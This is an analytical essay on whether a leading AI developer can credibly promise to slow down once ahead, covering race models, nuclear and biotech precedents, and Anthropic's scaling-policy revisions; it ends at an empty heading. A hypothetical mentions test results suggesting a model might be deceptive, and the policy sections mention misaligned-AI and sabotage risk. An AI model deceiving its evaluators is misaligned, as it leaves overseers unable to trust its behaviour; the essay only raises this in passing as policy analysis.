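When every team knows every capability, the result looks much like spending a lead. If the leader chooses safety level s and is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its chance of success would then be about s − Δ, while giving up would yield an expected payoff of s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. The leader can raise s without being overtaken until these two values are equal, which gives s = Δ/e. With a gap of 0.3 and the highest enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so there is a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same gap lets it choose 0.6.

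There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then gamble by cutting safety, and strong ones take more care. The formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
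| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity between teams raises the risk, and so does adding teams, with one exception. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because with many teams the winner is unlikely to be a weak one that took risks. Surprisingly, information about capabilities increases the danger. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, take the most care because they have no reason to think they are behind.

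Defenders of lead-then-slow can point out that a larger lead makes the winner safer in this model, while critics can cite its finding that one more team usually makes everyone less safe, even if that team's intentions are no worse than the others'. These results don't settle the dispute, because teams in the model start with their capabilities instead of racing to acquire them, so it leaves out the time lost to racing. The model also assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety, which critics doubt would happen.

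### What later models change

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the harm from a catastrophe exceed the whole benefit of winning. Two states either pause, which is safe, or race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they expect less harm and are nearly level, both race. In between is a world they call Trust, where each prefers to pause if the other does.

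Their fourth world, Subversion, matters most for lead-then-slow. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake the leader. So a leader can have good reasons to keep its promise even when its rival does not follow, but the rival then takes advantage of the pause.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which fear of catastrophe gives competitors no reason to wait. Standard investment theory predicts that competitors will wait when outcomes are volatile and mistakes are expensive. In this model, however, a catastrophe hits everyone, whoever causes it, so it cancels out when a competitor compares moving first with moving second. Whether this applies to AI seems to depend on how much a developer can lower its own risk by holding back.

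Information also has different effects when firms can respond to each other over time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at a fixed speed until they stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, the frontier cannot pass a definite limit, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If each learns of the other's stopping very slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. But faster detection does not always help, because when firms doubt each other's rationality, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. These results are compatible with those of the 2013 model, which concerns information about capability rather than about whether a rival has stopped.

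In recent work, more competitors still tend to raise the danger, and one economist has estimated how much time is lost when they join the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its baseline is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which three companies at full speed take 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With the same incentives, two companies would take 27.7 months and have a 53 percent chance, while four would take 14.6 months and have an 81 percent chance.

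In this model the third company therefore loses the world 9.7 months, more than the 6.3 months that the accounting allows for a leader with an 80 percent chance of slowing down. It also gains no lead, because the companies are identical and all arrive together. These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast, and depend on how danger adds up across companies. When Gan gave each company its own fixed danger, companies could race less hard as more joined, although total risk still rose in the cases he calculated.

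Gan also showed why a company would be slow to stop. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by 0.083. Under a common rule that sets one speed for all three companies, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. The rule would extend the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. Most of the difference comes from the commercial reward for being ahead, which one company can gain only if another loses it.

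His results also complicate the case for a high v. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would have cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the companies had kept the same speed. But they moved more of their computing power into capability research, so the chance fell only to 66 percent. If developers expect late safety work to be very productive, some may use that as a reason to go faster.

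In Gan's model, companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every capability finding immediately. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would advance a shared frontier, so each would bear the full danger it added. Real companies publish late and keep secrets, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Still, the result counts against lead-then-slow, because the danger of racing is removed in the model by preventing any company from gaining a lead.

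The effect of extra computing power and money on risk may also depend on the number of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can still lower the risk when there are few firms, because they spend part of them on safety, but they raise the risk when there are many.

These models also bear on whether a developer could do good by slowing down before it has a lead. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, one model implies that competitors should slow down if one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously. If so, a company that races gives up the chance to slow others down, which is a further drawback of racing. Gan is less hopeful. In his model, rivals slow down only partially when one company holds back, and under some conditions a small amount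 of restraint leads them to speed up.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come closest to modeling lead-then-slow. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the frontier moves beyond what that knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In one equilibrium, the follower always races, and the leader pauses, sometimes after racing a little further, until the follower or safety knowledge catches up. Once the firms are level, they go no faster than safety knowledge advances.

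Whether this equilibrium exists depends on the level of risk. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are possible, and the leader's choice depends on what it expects from its rival. In one worked example of this middle case, a leader that slows down against a rival that never will earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. Slowing down gives it a short safe interval, but it loses the lead. Against a rival that will match its pace after catching up, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety. Even against such a rival, the leader prefers to race forever if safety knowledge is too far behind.

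Hidden progress makes this kind of restraint harder to sustain. If firms see each other's models only after deployment, one of them can race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that delay.

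## Why leaders rarely stop

Whether lead-then-slow gains more time than it loses depends heavily on how likely a developer is to slow down once it is ahead. Critics think this is unlikely, and their argument doesn't require developers to be lying. Someone can make a promise in good faith, keep the same values, and still decide when the time comes that honoring it would be a mistake.

### A promise that stops being worth keeping

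Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when someone makes it, but its later steps are no longer best when the time comes to take them. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, using floods and patents as examples.

Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. Once houses are there, paying for dams and levees is better than letting the houses flood. The government can announce that it will never build levees, but people who understand this will build houses anyway, and the government will then build the levees. Patents pose the same problem. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, the monopoly only keeps others from using it cheaply, so the best policy from then on would be to cancel it.

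Kydland and Prescott set out the general problem for two periods. The government chooses a policy in each period, and people respond. Their choices in the first period depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. A government planning ahead should therefore weigh the second-period policy's direct effect, its effect on second-period choices, and its effect on first-period choices through people's expectations. By the second period, people have already made their first-period choices, so a government that chooses whatever then looks best ignores the effect on them and usually departs from its plan. This happens even if the government shares society's goals, knows what its actions will do, and takes the whole future into account.

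A promise to slow down AI later can fail in the same way. Suppose a company's managers measure gains and losses as percentages of what the company is worth to them. In this invented example, the promise is worth 8 because it attracts safety-minded recruits and the goodwill of legislators, while pausing for six months will lose them 10. The managers think there is a one-in-five chance that their model is dangerous in a way that a pause would help with. If it is, the pause lowers the chance of losing everything by 20 percentage points, so the safety benefit is worth 4 on average.

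When the managers make the promise, keeping it looks worthwhile because the total benefit of 12 exceeds the cost of 10. When the promise falls due, the company already has the recruits and goodwill, which account for 8 of that benefit. The managers now compare a cost of 10 with a remaining benefit of 4, and they carry on, even though they meant what they said and their values haven't changed.

If recruits and legislators expect the company to break its promise, they give it nothing in return, and its payoff is 0. It would do better to bind itself in advance, for a payoff of 2. But if people believe a promise that nobody can enforce, the company does best by making the promise and breaking it, for a payoff of 8. A careful developer therefore has this reason to bind itself only when its audience is sceptical.

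The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will fight. A leading AI developer would have to do something harder, because it would have to give up the option to keep doing what made it successful.

### The decision six months ahead

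Suppose a company has a six-month lead, and tests of its newest model have turned up behaviour that might be deception or a quirk of the tests. The company once promised to slow down at about this point, and its executives meet to decide whether to do so.

The chief financial officer describes the revenue the company would lose by pausing. Customers would not leave at once, but in six months rivals would sell something just as good. Some researchers would welcome the pause, while others joined to build the most capable models and could do that elsewhere. If those researchers left, the company would lose part of its lead. Investors put in their money expecting growth, and the company has signed contracts for chips relying on that money.

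A leading company does not know how long its lead is. It can compare released models, but a rival may have a stronger unreleased one. If the true lead is two months, a six-month pause leaves the company four months behind.

The test results don't settle much either. With the numbers above, a pause is worthwhile only if the managers think the danger is at least 50% likely, since half of 20 is 10. Strong enough evidence would therefore solve the commitment problem, because even a selfish company would then stop. With weaker evidence, the managers can reasonably decide to run more tests and meet again in a month, and then do the same at that meeting. Their calculation also leaves out losses to people outside the company. A government that counted those losses too would want the pause at much lower odds.

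Both short and long leads can discourage a pause. A two-month lead allows only a brief pause, which hardly seems worth the disruption, and a lead that short may be just a measurement error. A two-year lead allows a long pause, but with no rival close behind, executives feel they have time to go a little further before stopping, especially if they believe safety work is more productive on stronger models. By the time a pause feels urgent, the lead may have shrunk.

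This double bind is a prediction about how people behave, not a logical necessity. Some leads of medium length should be both worth spending and short enough to worry about. The history of nuclear weapons includes one case with a very long lead and one in which nobody could tell how long the lead was.

### The atomic bomb after the German threat had gone

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable. According to HistoryNet, the Allies knew that German physicists had started uranium research two years before the Americans and had quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for a reactor. But the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed,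 and that they never set up an industrial programme.

The Allies found convincing evidence that Germany was far from building a bomb only in November 1944. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the Alsos intelligence mission, went through captured papers in Strasbourg. They showed that the Germans had not begun to separate uranium-235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs, and had never achieved a chain reaction. The Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940, roughly four years behind.

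The Americans did not slow down. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb in the war and that Japan had no prospect of making one. In the same memorandum he expected the first American bomb by about 1 August and wrote that the United States "must maintain the leadership" in atomic energy after the war. By the end of March the project had spent almost $1.5 billion. Groves later recalled, in a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, that the first serious mention of not using the bomb came after Germany's surrender in May.

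Defenders of the decision can argue that the German threat was never its main reason. Groves told Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", and the war with Japan was still going on. But Groves had an interest in presenting the project's purpose as constant. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat was writing some forty years later and vouched only for the gist. The project could outlast its rivalry with Germany because people had other reasons, some of them good, for finishing the bomb.

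Rotblat, a Pole who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, did stop. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (1989), he called fear of the Germans his only reason for working on the bomb. When it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The museum describes him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

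*Rotblat Account* also records why other scientists who shared Rotblat's motive stayed. Most often, they wanted to see whether their calculations would prove right, and they thought that debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some were willing to wait even longer, until the bomb had ended the war with Japan, and only then work to prevent its further use. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. According to Rotblat, these scientists were a minority, and most of their colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work.

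The scientists who wanted to wait were following a small version of lead-then-slow, because they put off raising their doubts until a time when the bomb would already exist. Rotblat's departure could not influence them much, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons. He and his superior, James Chadwick, agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

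### The hydrogen bomb

In September 1949, President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Some scientists and politicians responded by proposing to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which they expected to be up to a thousand times as powerful. The United States was far ahead in atomic bombs, but no American knew how to make a hydrogen bomb, so it had no measurable lead in that weapon. The physicist Herbert York wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most American atomic scientists had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb four or five years after their own. It came after four years and six weeks, but nearly everyone in Washington treated it as a great surprise.

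The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, although it thought the effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Six of the eight members present wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. They did not think an American Super would deter the Soviet Union from building one, and they believed atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. They also hoped the United States would set an example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite all nations to join a pledge not to build such a weapon.

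The Atomic Energy Commission also opposed building the Super, by three votes to two. Its chairman sent the members' arguments to Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). Henry Smyth, who voted with the majority, argued that the government could more easily reverse a decision not to build than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean replied that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake the confidence of allies in Western Europe. He and Lewis Strauss suggested holding secret talks with the Soviet government first and developing the weapon if the talks failed.

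McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The Joint Chiefs had told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb while the United States did not. On 31 January 1950, Truman met for seven minutes with his three advisers on the question. By one account, he asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he replied that in that case there was no choice.

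Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, told the public that work on the bomb would continue "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved". This promise to build now and stop later had no deadline and did not explain what would count as satisfactory, and the Soviet Union had already rejected the American plan of 1946. Early in 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, privately urged Secretary of State Dean Acheson to block the first test, arguing that afterwards it would be too late to keep such weapons out of the world. Acheson did not try to change a plan that had so much technical and political momentum. The United States held its first test in November 1952, and the first Soviet thermonuclear test followed less than a year later.

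York later worked out what might have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had not. He concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would have had time to build their own bomb, and their much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected them in the meantime. He also thought that, without American tests to spur and inform them, the Soviets would most probably have tested a true superbomb in 1957 or 1958, not in 1955. If that is right, American racing brought the rival's weapon forward by two or three years. Lead-then-slow stops being worthwhile most quickly when racing speeds up the closest rival in this way.

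Bundy accepted York's technical argument but not its politics. He thought any president would have suffered the heaviest political damage if the Soviets had achieved a breakthrough while the United States stayed out by choice. So in his view Truman chose correctly between the options he had, but those options were too narrow.

Nobody proposed to Truman that the United States and the Soviet Union agree not to test a hydrogen bomb. Such a ban would not have needed inspectors. American instruments had just detected the Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory, and the General Advisory Committee held that nobody could be sure of having a working hydrogen bomb without testing it. Fermi and Rabi had come close to this idea. Bundy thought that secrecy and mutual hostility among the advisers kept anyone from developing it, though he did not claim that Stalin would have agreed.

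The atomic and hydrogen bomb programs both fit the double bind. In 1944 the Americans had a lead of about four years and no rival to fear in the short term, yet they kept working at full speed. In 1950 they did not know whether they had a lead, and they treated any delay as dangerous. In both cases, the people in charge did not seriously consider how much of the lead they could safely give up.

### Two cases of restraint

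In the early 1970s a few American laboratories learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain recombinant DNA experiments until an international meeting had considered the risks. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done most to make the technique practical. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

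The meeting, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975, replaced the moratorium with safety precautions graded by risk and advised against some experiments altogether. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into rules for the scientists it funded. The researchers who stopped led their field, but by months at most, because a competent laboratory could copy the method quickly. Their competition for discoveries and credit had not eased by 1974, but they stopped because they had thought of a specific way an experiment might cause harm.

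President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The United States had run a programme since the Second World War and had tested agents on a large scale in the 1960s, but it knew too little about the Soviet programme to say who was ahead. The American programme's official purpose was to allow retaliation in kind. When Nixon's government reviewed that rationale, it looked weak, because nuclear weapons already deterred biological attacks. Biological weapons were also slow and unpredictable, and American work on them could show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon ended offensive work and ordered the stocks destroyed without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

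Nixon's closure of the American biological weapons programme was unilateral restraint by a leading power, and later American governments kept to it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no system of inspection, and then secretly built a far larger programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992. A defender of racing can cite this as proof that rivals exploit restraint, though a critic can answer that the United States gave up very little, because the weapons would not have made it safer.

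### What set the cases of restraint apart

The people who stopped in 1969 and 1974 did not think that falling behind would be a disaster. Nixon's advisers believed that nuclear weapons gave enough protection, and a biologist who paused risked losing a discovery to a competitor, not a war. Oppenheimer's committee argued similarly against the hydrogen bomb, saying that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, but it did not persuade Truman. A backup weapon therefore helps only if the person deciding trusts it and can defend that judgement in public. Critics loudly accused Truman of being soft on communism, whereas Nixon's long anti-communist record protected him from that charge.

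In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that nobody won the electricity or car race in a way that changed the balance of power, because other countries soon had the technology too. Nuclear weapons are an exception because a country either has them or does not. He thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, where being two years behind means having somewhat worse machines, unless an AI could rapidly improve itself past some threshold. If he is right, a developer that gives up its lead before AI reaches that point loses much less than Truman feared losing. But the plan to lead first and slow down later is meant for the period when such rapid self-improvement might be possible, so leaders will probably find it hardest to stop at the time they promised to.

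The biologists also asked for little. Their moratorium covered a few kinds of experiment, and they had called for a meeting to review it, so nobody had to agree to stop indefinitely. The biotechnology industry hardly existed, and few people stood to lose money. By contrast, the Manhattan Project employed tens of thousands of people, and Groves had already planned how to continue it after the war. But size doesn't explain everything, because Nixon closed a large programme that was more than 25 years old.

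Grace's examples of vaccine trials and human cloning weaken the claim that technology is inevitable. Grace also lists nuclear power, genetically modified foods and geoengineering among the technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. People sometimes hold back even when the rewards are very large. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, puts the value of geoengineering at trillions of dollars a year by the middle of the century. It also estimates that holding back on vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, cost trillions of dollars and led to at least 100,000 deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic.

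These examples support lead-then-slow less than they first seem to, because in most of them people outside the race did the stopping. Regulators and research ethics boards blocked medical trials, and local opposition grew into national movements against nuclear power. Lead-then-slow, by contrast, requires a developer to restrain itself while it is winning. Among the cases here, only the biologists' moratorium involved leading researchers stopping their own work, and they had asked everyone else to stop at the same time.

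The claim that leaders rarely stop rests on four cases chosen by hand, so it is not a measured frequency. The cases are famous because somebody built a terrible weapon or because somebody held back. All four are American, and none involves private companies competing for customers. The two bombs are not independent cases, since several of the same people advised on both and the second followed from the first. AI Impacts has investigated only three cases on its list and describes the others as merely plausible. A proper count would also include leaders who quietly decided not to begin something, but they leave few records. The cases do show that a leader can stop, and that a race can continue after the original reason for it disappears.

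### What makes a promise credible

In his work on self-control, Schelling described a Denver clinic that treated people addicted to cocaine. A patient could leave the clinic a letter confessing to drug use. A doctor, for example, might address his to his licensing board. The clinic tested patients at random times and mailed the letter if a test came back positive. This made keeping the promise to stay off cocaine the better choice even on days when patients badly wanted to break it.

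The arrangement worked because the patient and the clinic had agreed beforehand what would trigger it. A developer that promises to slow down "when models become really dangerous" has not settled what counts as dangerous, and will have to decide when stopping means giving up a lot. Truman's "satisfactory plan" had the same defect. A nuclear explosion is a much better trigger, since everyone can agree that it has happened. AI offers few events that clear, but a developer can still name the tests and the scores before it knows whether they will be convenient. It can also state what would end the pause, as the biologists did, which makes stopping less frightening to agree to. Kydland and Prescott drew the same lesson for governments. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, they argued that rules make policymakers' announcements believable.

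Someone other than the developer also has to decide whether the trigger has occurred, just as the Denver patients did not read their own laboratory reports. Executives who judge their own test results will have the same reasons to wait another month as in the meeting described above. For AI, an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could decide, but only if the company cannot dismiss it for giving an unwelcome answer. Promises between countries can also fail when nobody has the right to check them, as the Soviet germ programme shows.

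Breaking the promise must also leave the company visibly worse off than keeping it. In the example with invented numbers, the company gains 6 by carrying on, the difference between a pause that costs 10 and a safety benefit of 4. A penalty of 7 would be enough to make it stop. If outsiders would notice only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be more than 12. A legal fine could be that large, and so could a payment to customers or a charity that a contract requires if the company goes back on its word. Damage to the company's reputation is a weaker penalty, especially if the promise was vague, because the company can claim that it never broke it. Nixon's decision needed no such penalty, because resuming the programme would have gained the United States little.

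Binding promises also have risks, since a developer might have to stop for a false alarm or while a reckless rival catches up. Smyth, who voted against the hydrogen bomb, did not want to announce in advance what would reverse the decision, because the American position would then depend on a specific Soviet act. Many people would rather add an escape clause, which releases the developer if rivals do not keep to a similar promise. Such a clause makes a promise easier to give, but also easier to abandon. Fermi and Rabi's pledge suggests a way to limit this problem. They expected instruments to detect a Soviet test, and the atomic stockpile would protect the United States if the pledge failed. An escape clause of that kind depends on something a rival has visibly done, whereas one that depends on the developer's own opinion of its rivals leaves the decision with the people who most want to continue.

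## Written promises to pause, and how they changed in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best record of how a written promise to pause changes as the time to keep it approaches. It is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, so readers can compare what it promised when dangerous models seemed distant with what it promises now.

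### The 2023 pledge and its escape clauses

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of AI capability and the protections each would need. If a model was going to reach a new level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Williams and Freund recalled in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

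The pledge was stricter than lead-then-slow because Anthropic would have had to stop at the same point whether it was first or third in the race.

Anthropic's pledge had a narrow escape clause from the start. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections, and would press the US government to regulate. After that change, an ordinary competitor's actions could release Anthropic from the pledge. Anthropic's changelog lists what it considers the most notable changes in version 2.0 but omits this one.

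METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had suggested a more demanding escape clause in 2023, which Karnofsky (2026) quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer could keep scaling if its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptably high risk and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and its own scaling was no longer safe. Few executives would want to put that in writing, so the admission would have been a modest penalty. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, now thinks this language was too dire.

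Anthropic also made the trigger for a pause less definite. Version 2.0 replaced predefined tests with a general case that the company's models were still far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed often. Those are good reasons, but a company that chooses its tests later can choose them knowing the results. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time and amended the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers at that level did not call for such protection. According to Karnofsky, some people had believed that the standard was meant to stop even employees with authorised access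 from stealing a model, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available.

### What version 3.0 dropped

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the general pledge to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the protections it considers necessary for more dangerous models are in the industry list, which Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Its stated reason is that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

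Anthropic still promises some things unconditionally. It will maintain its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It will publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, although it calls the goals "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

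The timing of the rewrite gave critics some reason to suspect that Anthropic had raised a threshold because its models were about to cross it. Under the old policy, once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had made the risk of misaligned AI acceptable. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached that threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one. However, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had pushed for it for about a year, and Anthropic had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage for its strongest models without waiting for any of them to cross the old threshold.

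Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong protections, which it could lower if rivals did not keep up, whereas under the rewrite it starts with weaker ones and adopts stronger ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The table shows what Anthropic has promised to do if its models become dangerously capable before its safeguards are ready. In version 3, the duties to delay apply only to AI that automates research.

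| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2 (2024–2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **A rival is about to reach the same level with weaker safeguards** | It may lower its safeguards and continue | It has no duty to delay |
| **Every rival near that level has strong safeguards** | It pauses until its safeguards are ready | It delays until it matches them |
| **No rival is near that level** | It pauses until its safeguards are ready | It delays while it has a significant lead |
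| **Too little to tell** | It pauses until its safeguards are ready | It has no duty to delay |

The last row matters most, because companies usually know little about their rivals' unreleased models. That ignorance was a reason to stop under version 2 but is a reason to continue under version 3.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. This does not commit the company to pausing, so outsiders cannot hold it to a pause. Anthropic used its freedom to pause in November, when it put off work on its next model for six weeks, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported.

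### The lead clause

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the closest thing to lead-then-slow that the company has put in its policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and still applied in mid-November, when the newest entry on Anthropic's policy page was its August Risk Report. The clause, headed "Anthropic in the lead", applies if Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic then promises to hold back both development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes that its lead is significant.

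Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold for automated AI research in either of two ways. The first is that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. For this, Anthropic has to observe or expect two normal years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, a combined measure of computing power and efficiency that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow about 81-fold in one year. The pace also has to be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and the trend has to seem likely to bring further acceleration.

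This definition leaves out other dangers. If Anthropic were far ahead with a model that could help a small team design a new biological weapon, the lead clause would not require it to delay, although the company has promised to apply at least its current protections to such a model.

Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since February. In April it specified that it meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity of its researchers. That is harder to meet, because doubling research inputs does not necessarily double progress. In July it ruled out cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

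The condition about rivals is harder still, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that something is not happening inside other companies. It has not defined "soon", and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether the clause applies. When METR assessed Anthropic's rate of progress in the autumn, Anthropic itself redacted material that could help other developers go faster, including forecasts for its future models. If its rivals are equally careful, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence about them.

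Suppose Anthropic thinks its lead is equally likely to be anything from two to ten months, and takes "soon" to mean within three months. Its best guess is a lead of six months, twice what the clause requires, but it is only 87.5 percent sure that no rival will catch up within three months. If "clear evidence" means being 95 percent sure, the clause does not apply. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Anthropic could have a real and quite long lead without triggering the promise.

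If the clause did apply, Anthropic would need a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, had become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models. It would also have to show that its own staff, up to the chief executive, could not use the models for such harm, and that the models were unlikely to cause it on their own. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers within about two years except by pausing, possibly for years, or by putting so much into security that the effect is similar. If he is right, Anthropic would probably still be delaying when its rivals caught up. The clause as written would therefore require Anthropic to use up nearly all of its lead, much more than the quarter that Amodei suggested in his ChinaTalk interview.

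But the promise ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant. Anthropic needs clear evidence about its rivals to start the delay, but not to end it. "Significant" is also undefined, so a company that starts with a six-month lead and regards two months as insignificant would stop delaying after four.

Anthropic decides whether each of these conditions is met. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a safety argument is good enough. If the argument relies heavily on the claim that rivals would create the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve it. Outsiders must review the Risk Report when it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. They can publish criticism but cannot stop a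 release. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

The conditions can all be met only if Anthropic reaches automated research first, with a lead it can demonstrate. A company is most likely to have such a lead while its models are still too weak for the clause to matter. At the threshold, AI is speeding up everyone's research and each company has more reason to hide its progress, so I expect the clause to apply rarely.

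### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

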